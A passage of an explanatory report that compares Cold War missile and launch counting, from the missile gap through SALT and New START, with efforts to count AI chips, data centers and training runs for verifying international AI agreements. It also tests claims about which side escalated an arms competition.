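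The agencies mostly took the second view. According to a 1968 review published in the CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970), the estimators decided that a lack of firm evidence of deployment did not mean there was none. They would have preferred to give no numbers, but defense planners needed them.

The Army's intelligence chief objected in a footnote to the August 1960 estimate (Office of the Historian, *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965*). He argued that much of the evidence pointed against a large force and that dismissing it led to overestimation. The estimate set out three possible programs, which would produce 200, 400 or 700 launchers by mid-1963. The Army and Navy chose 200, still more than double the true figure. The Army had the better argument, but nobody could tell how much better without knowing how much of the country had been searched.

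That information came from the CORONA satellites, which returned their first usable film in August 1960 and photographed an ICBM site that December. By September 1961 the agencies believed they had good coverage of more than half the areas where ICBMs were most likely to be. At eight launchers per complex, a force of 160 would have needed 20 complexes, and analysts should have seen about ten. They had found five confirmed or possible complexes, some still under construction.

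On September 21 the agencies cut their estimate from 50–100 launchers in June to 10–25 (Office of the Historian, *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces*, 1961). The low figure allowed for little more than the test range and one other complex, while the high figure allowed for a few complexes that the satellites had missed.

Besides photographs, the new evidence included a report in May from Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the West, that the missile gap was a hoax. Test data also revealed a smaller missile, the SS-7. The first Soviet ICBM, the SS-6, was cumbersome and could not be kept fueled for long, and analysts concluded that Soviet leaders had decided around 1958 to deploy only a few. American forecasters had assumed from the continued testing of the SS-6 that the Soviet Union would deploy it widely.

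Their next forecast, in September, was much better. The range was 75–125 launchers by mid-1963, and the actual number was 91. Forecasters could now start from sites they had seen under construction, and a new site took well over a year to complete. The Air Force dissented and predicted about 250.

The agencies had overestimated ICBMs but underestimated the shorter-range missiles aimed mainly at Europe. In August 1960 they forecast 250 launchers for these shorter-range missiles by mid-1963. A year later they expected 350–450 in 1962 or 1963, and conceded that Soviet planners wanted more of them than the agencies had supposed. The gap in ICBMs favored the United States, according to Bird and Bird in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*.

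### Wohlstetter's test of the forecasts

The missile gap helped convince many critics of arms spending that the United States always overestimated Soviet forces and then built too many weapons in response. In *Is There a Strategic Arms Race?* (1974), the nuclear strategist Albert Wohlstetter tested the claim about overestimates. He searched the annual statements of American defense secretaries from 1962 to 1972 for long-term predictions of Soviet missile and bomber numbers. He found 51 whose target dates had passed by mid-1972 and compared each with the official count made afterwards. He left out short-term predictions that covered little more than the completion of launchers already under construction.

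He used these statements instead of intelligence estimates because they gave precise ranges and the secretaries used them to justify defense programs. The high ends of the ranges were also supposed to be above the highest intelligence estimates, so if the statements were biased, they should have been too high.

| Soviet weapon | Predictions | Average ratio of mid-range prediction to actual number | High ends above the actual number |
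|---|---|---|---|
| ICBMs | 11 | 0.67 | 2 |
| Submarine-launched missiles | 15 | 0.74 | 3 |
| Heavy bombers | 14 | 0.91 | 2 |
| Medium bombers | 11 | 0.77 | 2 |

The middle of the range exceeded the actual number in only 2 of the 51 cases, and even the high end did so in only 9.

These ratios make the forecasts look better than they were, because many of the weapons already existed when the secretaries made their predictions. Suppose 700 launchers are finished or under construction, a secretary predicts 900, and the total turns out to be 1,300. The prediction is 69% of the actual number, but the secretary foresaw only 200 of the 600 additions. Wohlstetter excluded the existing weapons in this way for missiles and found that actual growth averaged three times the mid-range prediction for ICBMs and about twice the prediction for submarine-launched missiles.

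He thought officials had overcorrected after the missile gap. Many American strategists also believed about 200 missiles were enough to deter an attack, and assumed that Soviet leaders agreed. The Soviet Union had roughly 200 ICBMs in 1964–65 but 570 by mid-1967. Observers then repeatedly took pauses in construction as signs that the buildup was ending, though bad weather or a change of missile type may have caused them. The CIA's *Soviet Strategic Force Development* gives a compatible explanation, that forecasters in the 1960s did not recognize how much Soviet leaders would sacrifice to match or exceed American missile deployments.

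The 51 predictions are weaker evidence than 51 independent predictions would be. Many came from the same annual statement and covered successive years, so one mistaken assumption could produce several errors. The study period also begins just after the largest known overestimate. The study refutes the claim that American officials invariably overestimated Soviet forces, but it doesn't establish a permanent bias in the other direction, and Wohlstetter didn't claim one. He thought officials sometimes guessed too high, sometimes too low and sometimes correctly, and that neither kind of error necessarily led to bigger budgets.

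The best-known reply was "Apes on a Treadmill" (1975) by Paul C. Warnke, a former defense official. His grandson, Warnke (2019), writes in *The Wohlstetter-Warnke Debate in Foreign Policy* that Paul Warnke disputed the premise that it mattered who was ahead, but not Wohlstetter's scholarship or conclusions. In his view, each country copied the other. The United States had responded to Soviet missile defenses by building its own and putting several warheads on each missile, and the Soviet Union was following.

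Warnke's example also shows a limitation of counting missiles and bombers, as Wohlstetter did. Replacing a missile's single warhead with three doesn't change the count, so the comparison would miss that part of the competition. Arms control negotiators had the same difficulty.

### Why SALT counted launchers

The first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) produced the five-year *Interim Agreement* (1972). Under it, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to start building any more fixed launchers for land-based ICBMs after July 1, 1972. Such a launcher is usually a silo, a reinforced shaft in the ground.

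The agreement does not say how many of these launchers either country had. The OSD Historical Office, which writes the Pentagon's official history, puts the resulting limits at 1,054 for the United States and 1,618 for the Soviet Union. American intelligence counted 1,527 Soviet ICBM launchers in operation that October, according to *Soviet Forces for Intercontinental Attack* (1972). The other 90 or so were presumably still under construction.

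The United States and the Soviet Union limited launchers because they could count them without inspectors. Perry (1977), a researcher at the RAND Corporation, recounts in *The Faces of Verification* that the United States had demanded on-site inspection since 1946. The Soviet Union usually refused, calling it an excuse for espionage, and in 1970 ruled it out completely. By then some American officials had been arguing for five years that they could verify limits on launchers from a distance.

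A silo takes a long time to build and can't be moved, so a satellite has many chances to photograph it. A spare missile can be stored in an ordinary building, and a closed silo looks the same from above whether or not it contains a missile. Critics found the compromise of counting silos instead of missiles absurd. The press essay *Reflections The SALT Process* pointed out that it is warheads that kill people, and SALT I did not limit them.

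To check compliance, each country relied on what the agreement called "national technical means", which in practice meant its own satellites and other sensors. Each promised not to interfere with the other's sensors or impede them through deliberate concealment. If one country covered its silos to hide them, the other could therefore object to the cover without having to prove what was underneath. But the ban on concealment exempted existing construction practices, and Perry reports that American officials came to believe the Soviet Union was exploiting this exemption.

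Definitions caused disputes too. The two sides agreed that silo dimensions must not increase significantly, and set the limit at 10–15%. They could not agree on what made a missile "heavy", so the United States announced its own definition. Defense Secretary James Schlesinger later doubted that such one-sided statements bound the Soviet Union.

Even counting the shafts was difficult. The Soviet Union built some new ones that resembled missile silos but said they were for launch control. The Heritage Foundation's *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification* includes them among the alleged Soviet violations, though the US government eventually accepted the Soviet explanation.

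The SALT II treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1979 but the US Senate never approved, used a counting rule for missiles with multiple warheads. The United States could not see how many warheads were on a missile in a closed silo, but its sensors could observe test flights. According to the Congressional Research Service (1982), it therefore argued for counting each missile as carrying the most warheads its type had been tested with. The rule applied to three Soviet missile types that had flown with both single and multiple warheads. It made counting possible, but it overstated the total if some missiles carried fewer warheads. In the data for the treaty, the Soviet Union listed 1,398 ICBM launchers, 608 of them for missiles with multiple warheads.

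### What New START added and what ended with it

New START, which took effect in 2011, limited warheads directly. The United States and Russia could each deploy up to 1,550 warheads on up to 700 missiles and bombers, and could each have up to 800 launchers and bombers, deployed or not. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit, says the treaty provided for short-notice inspections, regular exchanges of data and notifications of changes.

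Inspectors could choose a deployed missile at a base and check whether it carried the number of warheads its owner had declared. Because the owner did not know in advance which missile they would choose, a few inspections could discourage false declarations across a whole force. Bombers were an exception, since each counted as one warhead however many weapons it could carry. *New START expires*, from the Uzbek news site buzb.uz, reports more than 300 inspections and 25,000 notifications over ten years.

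The US State Department regularly published totals from the data exchanges, which helped independent analysts. They lost most of this information before the treaty expired. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. In early 2023 Russia suspended its participation and stopped sending data, and the United States responded in kind, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*.

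American assessments also became less precise. The State Department reported that Russia was probably close to the warhead limit during much of 2024 and may have exceeded it by a small number for part of the year. Without inspections, the United States based that judgment on national technical means (its own sensors). These narrowed the range considerably but couldn't establish whether Russia had exceeded the limit.

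New START expired on February 5, 2026, leaving no legally binding limits on the US or Russian arsenal and no negotiations under way to replace them, according to the Arms Control Association's *The End of New START and What's Next?* (2026). Outsiders can still count silos and submarines in satellite images, but they have lost a reason to assume that each country deploys close to 1,550 warheads. The data exchanges and inspections can no longer resume under the treaty.

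This matters because either country could deploy many more warheads without building new silos or submarines. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that the United States could raise the number on its ICBMs from 400 to as many as 800 and realistically add 400 to 500 on submarines. Russia could add about 400 on ICBMs and 200 to 300 on submarines. Most of these changes would take months or years, but the United States could load nuclear weapons onto bombers within days or weeks. If both countries loaded as many warheads as possible, their deployed arsenals could nearly double.

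One of the article's authors has proposed, with Igor Morić of Princeton University, that countries use "cooperative technical means" to make up for some of the lost information. The countries would agree to let one another monitor their launchers and bombers with national or commercial satellites. This could make launcher counts more reliable, but satellites would still not show how many warheads each missile carried.

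### China's silos

China has never accepted a treaty limit on its nuclear forces or published a warhead total, so outsiders have had to find its missile sites themselves. In *Eyes in the Sky*, Korda (2026) describes how his colleague Hans Kristensen used a short state television video of a military exercise to locate a missile training area of 1,000 square kilometers. Satellite images showed that China was building silos there under inflatable domes like those that cover tennis courts in winter.

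The domes protected the silos from desert weather and hid the work beneath them, but they were also distinctive enough for analysts to search for. Within a month in 2021, researchers including Korda used them to find three much larger fields with room for 320 silos in total. That was more than twice as many as Russia had in operation and about 130 fewer than the United States had. US Strategic Command quickly confirmed the discoveries, so the number of silos is not seriously in doubt.

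Counting silos doesn't give the number of missiles, because a country may build silos faster than it produces missiles, or deliberately leave some empty so that an attacker has to aim at all of them. The United States once planned a similar scheme, moving 200 MX missiles among 4,600 shelters. In its December 2025 report on China's military, the Pentagon said that China had probably loaded more than 100 missiles into the three fields. If the number is close to 100, a little under a third of the silos are loaded. The estimate comes from intelligence that outsiders can't examine.

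The number of warheads per missile adds to the uncertainty. The three fields hold 100 warheads if China has loaded 100 silos with single-warhead missiles, and will hold 960 if it fills all 320 with missiles carrying three each. The silos could look the same from above in both cases.

The Federation of American Scientists publishes its counts in the Nuclear Notebook, a series in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. The Notebook generally gives a single rounded number for a country's stockpile and explains in words how reliable it is. It expresses the most confidence in its estimates for the United States, Russia, Britain and France, less in its estimate for China, and the least in those for India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea, where information is scarcer. Readers can tell which estimates are firmer, but they don't get a range to check against later disclosures.

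One such disclosure allowed an unusually good test. In 2010 Kristensen and his colleague Robert Norris were about to publish an estimate of 5,100 American warheads when the Obama administration declassified the actual number, 5,113. Their estimate was off by about a quarter of one percent. This is strong evidence that careful work with public documents can produce an accurate count, though a match that close probably involved some luck. It is much weaker evidence that the estimate for China is accurate, because China has released far fewer documents and no total to check the estimate against.

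### Launches into orbit and missile tests

Space launches are much easier to count than warheads. A rocket heading to orbit burns for several minutes, hot enough for infrared satellites to detect. Only a few governments have such satellites, but other observers can look for the object that the rocket leaves in orbit. In a low orbit, the object circles the Earth about every 90 minutes and, as the planet turns beneath it, comes within range of radars and telescopes in many countries. An observer who misses it on the first day can usually find it later.

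The astrophysicist Jonathan McDowell has compiled a public catalog of launches and space objects going back to Sputnik. He combines the US military's tracking data with countries' registrations at the United Nations, announcements by launch operators and reports from amateur observers. He can partly check these sources against one another. For example, the United States doesn't publish the orbits of its secret satellites, but amateurs have found many of them with small telescopes or binoculars. To keep a satellite launch out of the catalog, a country would have to hide the satellite from all these observers for as long as it stayed in orbit.

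The catalog is less reliable for launch attempts that failed before reaching orbit, because they left nothing to track. It can also show that a satellite exists without showing what it is for.

Missile tests are harder for the public to count because the evidence disappears quickly. An ICBM's warhead flies for about half an hour and then comes down, often in the ocean or on a closed test range. Governments with the right sensors can still count launches well. In a draft briefing from February 1961, which the CIA later released, the head of the agency's estimates board expressed confidence that the intelligence agencies had detected virtually all successful Soviet ICBM and space launches. Failures were harder to count, and CIA director Allen Dulles had told senators in 1960 that the agency did not know how many missiles had failed before leaving the ground.

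Independent analysts have no infrared satellites, so they depend largely on warnings to ships and aircraft, statements by the testing country, and announcements by other governments, such as those Japan and South Korea make about North Korean launches. If nobody announces a test, analysts may never learn of it.

Observers also cannot always tell whether a launch was a missile test. In December 1957 most American intelligence agencies treated the first two Soviet flights from the new range as the start of ICBM testing, but the Joint Staff's intelligence deputy thought their main purpose was to prepare for launching satellites. In October 2021 the Financial Times reported that China had tested a nuclear-capable hypersonic weapon that summer by sending it around the globe. China's foreign ministry said the country had tested a reusable spacecraft.

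## How AI counts compare with missile and launch counts

AI compute is harder to count from outside than silos or satellites, even though chip makers and their customers publish far more than the Soviet Union did. The table compares missiles, space launches, AI chips and training runs on six points.

| | Land-based missiles | Space launches | AI chips | Training runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit | Launcher, usually a silo | Launch into orbit | H100e | FLOP |
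| Visible from outside | Silo yes, missile no | Yes | Building yes, chips no | No |
| Signal when in use | Test flights | Heat, then an object in orbit | Heat and power use, whatever the task | None that reliably separates it from inference |
| Growth | 2.4-fold in the year to mid-1963 (Soviet ICBM launchers) | Past counts stay correct | Sales grow about 2.5-fold a year | Largest runs grow about fivefold a year |
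| Who can check | Governments, and private analysts for silos | Many governments and amateurs | Private analysts, often from the same sources | The developer, and partly its cloud provider |
| Usual error | Small for silos, several-fold for warheads | Close to zero | Factor of 1.5 for the world total | About 10% with full disclosure, a factor of 3 to 31 without |

Even a handful of missiles matters. In 1957 the CIA treated ten missiles in the hands of trained units as a military capability, whereas ten AI chips have no strategic importance. A missile also has only one purpose, while 50,000 chips may be used to train a model one month and recommend videos the next. Companies can also use chips in another country without moving them, so an analyst has to choose whether to count chips by owner, location or user, a choice that doesn't arise when counting missile silos.

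Missiles can also be hard to tell apart. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 banned the Soviet SS-20 but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), experts developed equipment that distinguished them by the neutrons they gave off. This worked because the missiles carried different warheads. An H100 is physically the same chip whether it is training a model or answering customers, so inspectors could not learn what its owner bought it for by measuring the chip itself.

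A training run also has no distinct signal like a launch's burst of heat or the object it leaves in orbit. The building where the run takes place may draw power and give off heat before, during and after it. Outsiders may not learn that a run took place unless the developer releases the model, and even then they often don't learn where or when it happened.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think it would probably be difficult to tell what chips are doing from measurements such as power use if a government were trying to mislead the observer. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, are more pessimistic. They write that it is very hard to classify the work reliably even when nobody is hiding anything and there is a lot of data on how the hardware is used. Satellite analysts have much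 less data on hardware use.

Launch counts also have the advantage of independent observers, while AI counts often rely on the same sources, so an additional AI count may add little evidence.

### How quickly a count goes out of date

A launch that took place in 1965 is still one launch, but a count of chips is correct only for its date. If the stock doubles at a steady rate, the error from an old count is easy to calculate:

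Current stock ÷ old count = 2^(age of count ÷ doubling time)

Epoch AI finds that the computing power added each quarter has been doubling about every nine months since 2024. If the total stock is growing at the same rate, a count that is six months old gives:

2^(6 ÷ 9) ≈ 1.59

The true stock is then 1.59 times the old count, so the old count is 37% too low. If the stock doubled every 12 months, the count would be 29% too low. At the faster rate, a perfectly accurate count from six months ago is off by more than the typical margin of error in a new estimate, a factor of 1.5. The 20 million H100e at the end of 2025 would have grown to almost 32 million by the end of June. That increase is about ten times what Epoch AI counted for all Chinese owners in December.

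Fast growth is not unique to AI. The number of Soviet ICBM launchers rose from 38 to 91 in the year to mid-1963, nearly the same rate. But a count six months out of date missed about 20 launchers, and analysts could already see many of the new sites under construction. Data centers also take a long time to build, so satellite images give some warning of new ones. They give much less warning of better chips. The record for power at a single site doubles every ten months (a factor of 2.3 a year), according to Epoch AI, while the record for computing capacity doubles every seven (a factor of 3.3 a year), according to *Largest AI Data Center*. An analyst who tracks only power will miss the remaining factor of about 1.4, which comes from chips that do more with the same electricity.

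Individual companies don't grow steadily, so updating an old count by assuming steady growth can give the wrong figure. Broadcom's shipments of Google's TPU chips doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, reaching 2 million H100e, according to Epoch AI. Applying the global trend to the second-quarter figure would have given about 1.26 million. Company accounts also lag behind shipments. At the end of October 2026, Nvidia's latest accounts ran only to July and included no sales of its new Rubin chips, which it had recently started shipping.

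### What makes AI easier to count

In 1960 American analysts had to guess how many Soviet factories were making missiles, but the main makers of AI chips today are well known and depend on very few suppliers. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced circuits.

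Their cooling equipment also makes the large sites easy to spot, and American ones normally need air permits. Publicly traded companies have to tell investors roughly what they earn and spend. Cold War analysts had no comparable evidence about Soviet missiles.

But most of this evidence exists because companies want customers and investors and need permission to build. A secret government project would publish no accounts and might not put its permits online, but it would still produce heat and need chips from somewhere. Evidence of heat and chip supplies is the most likely to remain available if a country stopped cooperating, though researchers disagree somewhat about which to rely on.

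### What 46% coverage means

Epoch AI's estimate of December 3, 2026 that its site database covers 46% of the world's AI compute in use (90% interval 30% to 79%) comes from a simple division:

Coverage = H100e operating at listed sites ÷ H100e in use worldwide

Coverage is the total from adding up sites one at a time, divided by the total from chip sales. For March 31, 2026, these totals were 5.2 million and 20.2 million, so coverage was 26%. The 20.2 million is about the same as the total sold by the end of 2025, which fits the usual assumption that chips are deployed one quarter after they are sold. Coverage was about 15% when Epoch AI launched the database in November 2025, and 44% in September 2026.

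The interval is wide because both numbers are estimates. Coverage would be higher than 46% if the listed sites held faster chips than Epoch AI assumes, and lower if the world total were larger. Coverage also looks too high because the sales data leaves out the missing Chinese makers, and too low because it still counts retired chips.

Most of the other 54% is not secret. Epoch AI gives priority to large sites and, with some exceptions, leaves out those that opened before 2024. Epoch AI's *data centers* lists 99 sites totaling 20.4 GW, an average of about 206 MW each, so a company with many 50 MW buildings could easily have most of its chips outside the database without hiding anything. If the world had about 40 million H100e in use, the database would be missing about 22 million, or between 8 and 28 million across the interval. Some of the missing chips could be at a secret site, but no one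 could tell that from the total.

For the same reason, finding nothing is weak evidence that nothing is there. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 20% chance that a country has a secret data center, and that a search would find it 46% of the time. If the search finds nothing, the chance falls only to 12%. If a search that would find the site 90% of the time found nothing, the chance would fall to about 2%.

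Even the 12% is probably too optimistic, because it uses coverage as the probability of finding a hidden site. Epoch AI usually starts from public leads, so the 46% consists largely of sites whose owners weren't trying to hide them. If a search had only a 10% chance of finding a deliberately hidden site, finding nothing would lower the analyst's estimate from 20% to 18%.

The satellites of 1961 gave better evidence from similar coverage because they searched by area and could find launchers that no one had announced. The large force that American agencies feared would also have needed about 20 launch complexes. If complexes were scattered at random and the satellites had searched half the likely area, the chance of missing all 20 would have been about one in a million, compared with one in two if there were only one complex. Outside searches are therefore much better at ruling out a large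 hidden program with many sites than at ruling out one hidden building.

### How small a site can be found

Koopmanschap and Barten put the smallest site that satellites can practically identify at about 10 MW, or 10,000 H100e, if nobody is trying to hide it. A 10 MW building may cover only 2,000 square meters but need cooling towers or a large chiller plant. In the United States, 43% of very large commercial buildings have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of the rest, so towers beside a small building stand out. Below 10 MW, the cooling equipment looks increasingly like that of many ordinary buildings.

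Koopmanschap and Barten's figure depends heavily on one test by Joshua Clymer, whose program for recognizing data centers identified every site above 10 MW in his sample but missed all four of the smaller ones. Four sites are too few to establish where detection fails. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the limit comes from a single public analysis, and that an intelligence agency, or anyone putting in more effort, might find smaller sites.

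Electricity records would not distinguish a 10 MW AI data center from factories, cryptocurrency mines and other data centers, which also draw steady loads. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 MW worldwide, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW. Inspectors could visit all the sites above 10 MW, but probably not all those above 0.1 MW.

They also think a government making a serious effort at concealment might hide a site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100e from satellites, though the upper end would be difficult. At 40% utilization, 10,000 H100e could perform about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days, roughly three times Epoch AI's estimate of GPT-4's training compute. In the same period, 100,000 H100e could perform about 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, slightly more than the estimate for Grok 4.

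The limit is also likely to rise when measured in computing power. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that chips become about 1.6 times as efficient each year. At that rate, a 10 MW building would hold ten times as much compute after five years and look much the same from above.

### What the verification proposals say about undeclared sites

None of the main proposals for verifying an international AI agreement relies on public evidence alone. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) describe ten methods, five of which a country could use without another country's permission: remote sensing, whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs data and financial intelligence. They consider these a valuable start that can reveal large facilities and unusual movements of hardware. They are more optimistic than most about infrared images, because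 the heat from chips is hard to mask. But they conclude that such methods are limited when a country is determined to hide what it is doing or spreads its chips over many smaller sites.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) are more skeptical in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. They treat finding undeclared clusters as a separate task from checking declared ones, and they count satellite images and open-source information only as supplements. Their test for a method is whether they can describe a plausible defense against every way they have identified to evade it, and neither source passes.

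Other evidence can still usefully supplement satellite imagery, because hiding from a satellite takes extra work and extra people, any of whom might talk. Baker and colleagues count 287 people credited on OpenAI's GPT-4 paper, 529 on Meta's Llama 3 paper and 1,254 on Google's Gemini paper. They therefore include whistleblower programs, interviews and national intelligence among their six main layers of verification, although they say it is unclear how effective any of the three would be. A secret project could use a smaller and more closely watched group, which would be easier if AI did more of the research.

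Harack and colleagues explain that the search is hard because a country that shows inspectors one data center still can't prove that it has no others. They suggest that inspectors account for the world's chips instead. The supply is finite, so the more chips inspectors can account for, the fewer are left for a secret site.

Koopmanschap and Barten try this with public data. Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips to an owner. (Koopmanschap and Barten write "chips", but the figures match Epoch AI's totals in H100e.) Of the other 4.5 million, 1.12 million were in the category for China and 3.36 million belonged to smaller or unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect analysts could trace much of this too, leaving about a million unaccounted for. They take that million as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

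The limit offers little reassurance, because in 90 days a million H100e could perform more than ten times the computation used to train Grok 4. The million is also a small difference between two large estimates, so a 5% error in the world total would either double it or remove it. And tracing chips to an owner doesn't show where they are. If the owner is helping its government hide a site, the chips inside will be among the 15.7 million that analysts have already accounted for. Subtraction could become a strong method if analysts had production records from the factories and a way to confirm where the chips are.

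### Why some researchers prefer to track chips

Scher and Thiergart argue that an agreement should mainly track chips instead of looking for data centers. Their main reason is distributed training, in which several sites work on one model. A run that needs 100,000 H100s could use 20 sites with 5,000 each. Each site would need only about 6 MW, as much as 5,500 American homes use. They think a government determined to break an agreement could easily afford to split up the run, even if that made it 30% more expensive.

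They also point out that most data centers have nothing to do with AI. In 2024, AI accounted for less than a fifth of data center electricity, and some of the rest went to classified government systems that no country wants foreigners to inspect. Searching for data centers would therefore cause many disputes over sites with no AI chips. The chips come from fewer than 20 factories, where inspectors could count them before they are shipped around the world.

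This is a better basis for an agreement, but it does little for outside analysts, who can't follow a chip from the factory to a rack. It also misses the chips that companies bought before tracking began. The fast growth that makes old counts outdated would reduce these chips' share of the total. If the stock continued to grow 2.5-fold each year and inspectors registered every new chip, the older ones would make up 40% after one year and 16% after two. Their number would stay the same, though, and 16% of a very large stock could be enough for a secret training run.

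Koopmanschap and Barten reach a similar conclusion. If inspectors could track all new chips, they would need to search for hidden ones only once, at the start of the agreement. But as algorithms improve and dangerous models need less compute, ever smaller sites would matter. They expect the search for hidden sites to fail before chip tracking does. Scher and Thiergart would still monitor data center construction, so the disagreement is about which method to rely on more.

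### What inspections and hardware checks would add

Inspectors can count chips directly, so they don't have to guess about cooling, chip types and empty racks. Baker and colleagues suggest checking random samples instead of every chip, using identifiers that are hard to fake. Suppose a country has registered 10 million chips and secretly moved 100,000 of them. If inspectors ask to see 300 chosen at random, they have a 95% chance of finding at least one missing. If only 10,000 had been moved, they would need to check about 3,000 for the same chance. Satellite images are far less sensitive. But sampling works only for registered chips, so inspectors would also need access to the factories.

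The number of visits would still be a constraint. Wasil and colleagues mention the precedent of New START, which allowed 18 inspections a year. At that pace, visiting each of the 99 sites in Epoch AI's database once would take five and a half years. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) says physical inspections are possible now but take a lot of labor and can't provide continuous monitoring. Quoting Brundage and colleagues, it calls the most demanding kind of audit, with short-notice visits, destructive tests of sample hardware and monitoring for active deception, "not yet technically and organizationally feasible".

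Checks built into the chips could run between visits. In one proposal, a chip answers signals from servers in known places. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds can be at most 1,500 kilometers away. Using several servers would narrow down its position. The chip signs its replies with a secret digital key, and Scher and Thiergart warn that anyone who extracted the key could fake the chip's location.

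Hardware could also help outside observers tell training from inference, which they can't do reliably now. Chips that train a model together must constantly exchange large amounts of data, while a chatbot's answers are only text. Scher and Thiergart propose limiting the connections between groups of chips. For example, 128 chips could have fast links to one another but an outside link that is fast enough for answers and too slow for training. Inspectors could check the cables without seeing the company's code. Baker and colleagues propose adding sensors and devices that sample the data passing between chips, and comparing the results with what the owner says the chips were running.

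Most of this equipment does not exist yet in a form that rival governments would trust. Harack and colleagues judge that countries could not verify rules on data center computations today, but could after five years of serious effort. Governments would also have to tell rivals where their chips are, which could help those rivals choose targets in a war. Baker and colleagues note that the United States and the Soviet Union faced a similar risk and still told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were.

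## Testing claims about who escalated

To escalate is to raise the scale or pace of a competition. An official who says a rival escalated may mean that the rival has more compute, moved first, was not responding to anyone, or broke a promise. Speakers often move from one of these claims to another, although each needs different evidence.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
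| They have more | Counts of both sides for the same date, with the same unit and the same rule about rented equipment | A count for the rival that stays below the accuser's own even at the top of its error range |
| They moved first | The date of the first comparable step on each side | An earlier step by the accuser |
| They were not responding to us | The date of the decision and some record of the reasons | Records showing that the accuser's own step prompted it |
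| They broke a promise | The words of the promise and an act that they forbid | An exception in the text, or an act that it doesn't cover |

A country may move first and still have less compute than its rival. It may also respond to a rival's step with a much larger one. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes US technology controls and China's "escalatory response" to them, so it places the United States first in that exchange but still treats China as escalating.

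### Britain's naval scare of 1909

In March 1909 the British government asked Parliament for four new dreadnoughts, with the option of four more. Dreadnoughts were large, fast battleships whose heavy guns had made older ones obsolete. In January the navy minister, Reginald McKenna, had written to Prime Minister H. H. Asquith that Germany was secretly building ahead of its published schedule. He thought Germany would certainly have 13 of the new ships (including battle cruisers) in spring 1911, and probably 21 a year later. Germany actually had 5 in spring 1911 and 9 in spring 1912, when Britain had at least 15.

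McKenna's evidence was largely about capacity. Krupp, the German arms maker, had enlarged the works that made heavy guns and their mountings, which often delayed a battleship's completion. McKenna concluded that Germany could now build dreadnoughts as fast as Britain. Some of the information came from H. H. Mulliner, who ran a British arms company that wanted navy orders. Mulliner may well have been right about Krupp's workshops, but a larger workshop doesn't show that anybody has ordered more ships. Germany had 13 dreadnoughts by late 1912, as its navy minister, Alfred von Tirpitz, had said it would.

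The charge that Germany had moved early had some basis. Tirpitz had promised contracts for two ships before the German parliament voted the money. He said he did this to stop the shipyards from raising their prices. But the ships were not ready any earlier as a result. Nor had Germany broken a promise to Britain, since the schedule was set by a German law that parliament could change. Germany could also argue that it was responding to Britain, which had launched the first dreadnought in 1906.

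By the end of July Britain had committed itself to all eight ships, though McKenna then pointed mainly to Italian and Austrian building plans.

### The Soviet tests of 1961

In the dispute of 1961, by contrast, everyone agreed on what had happened and when. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had stopped testing nuclear weapons in late 1958 without signing a treaty. At the end of August 1961 the Soviet Union announced that it would resume testing, and it did so on September 1. Over about two months it carried out more than 50 tests, including the largest nuclear explosion in history.

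So the Soviet Union was clearly the first of the three to resume testing. It was harder to settle whether it had broken a promise. In August 1959 it had said it would not resume unless "the Western powers" did. France, which had never joined the moratorium, tested four weapons in the Sahara between February 1960 and April 1961. Soviet officials argued that France was a member of NATO and that its tests helped the whole alliance. American officials replied that the United States and Britain had tested nothing. But President Dwight Eisenhower had announced in December 1959 that the United States considered itself free to resume and would give notice before it did. Soviet officials could therefore say the Americans had already stopped treating the moratorium as binding.

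That argument was about the meaning of two public statements, so no seismometer could settle it. The date of the first explosion also didn't show when Soviet leaders had decided to test. The physicist Andrei Sakharov later recalled that Premier Nikita Khrushchev told weapons scientists on July 10, more than seven weeks before the first test, that testing would resume. That was after the last French test, so the decision could have been a response to it. But it also came during the Berlin crisis, and the scientists had new designs to try. The United States tested underground on September 15, so soon afterward that it must have had some preparations in place too.

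### Who has more AI compute

Published counts are most useful for testing the claim that a rival has more compute. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025, five American companies had about 71% of the world's AI compute and Chinese owners had just over 5%. If the Chinese figure were too low by a factor of 1.5 and the American figure too high by the same factor, the American companies would still have about six times as much. Under ChinaTalk's broader count, which adds smuggled and rented chips, they would have about twice as much.

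Spending shows a similar gap. Kyle Chan, a China technology analyst at the Brookings Institution, told a House committee in written testimony that Alibaba plans to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, or roughly $18 billion a year. Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025, and together with three other American companies it planned to spend $650 billion in 2026.

The United States therefore has more AI compute than China on any of the published definitions. An American official who claims the opposite is wrong, but a Chinese official who correctly cites the US lead hasn't shown who moved first or why.

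Forecasts are much less secure, and it is easy to repeat McKenna's mistake with a data center. Epoch AI mentions a report that Huawei's Horinger campus could eventually grow to 50 buildings in an unconfirmed second phase. The three buildings in operation in August 2026 averaged 27,000 H100e:

50 buildings × 27,000 H100e = 1.35 million H100e

That is more than Epoch AI's count for all Chinese owners at the end of 2025. But in August Huawei had only one more building under construction and another close to opening, and it had not started Building 3. An analyst could truthfully report that the campus "could" hold more than a million H100e, but readers might mistake that for a plan.

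### Dating Horinger against the export rules

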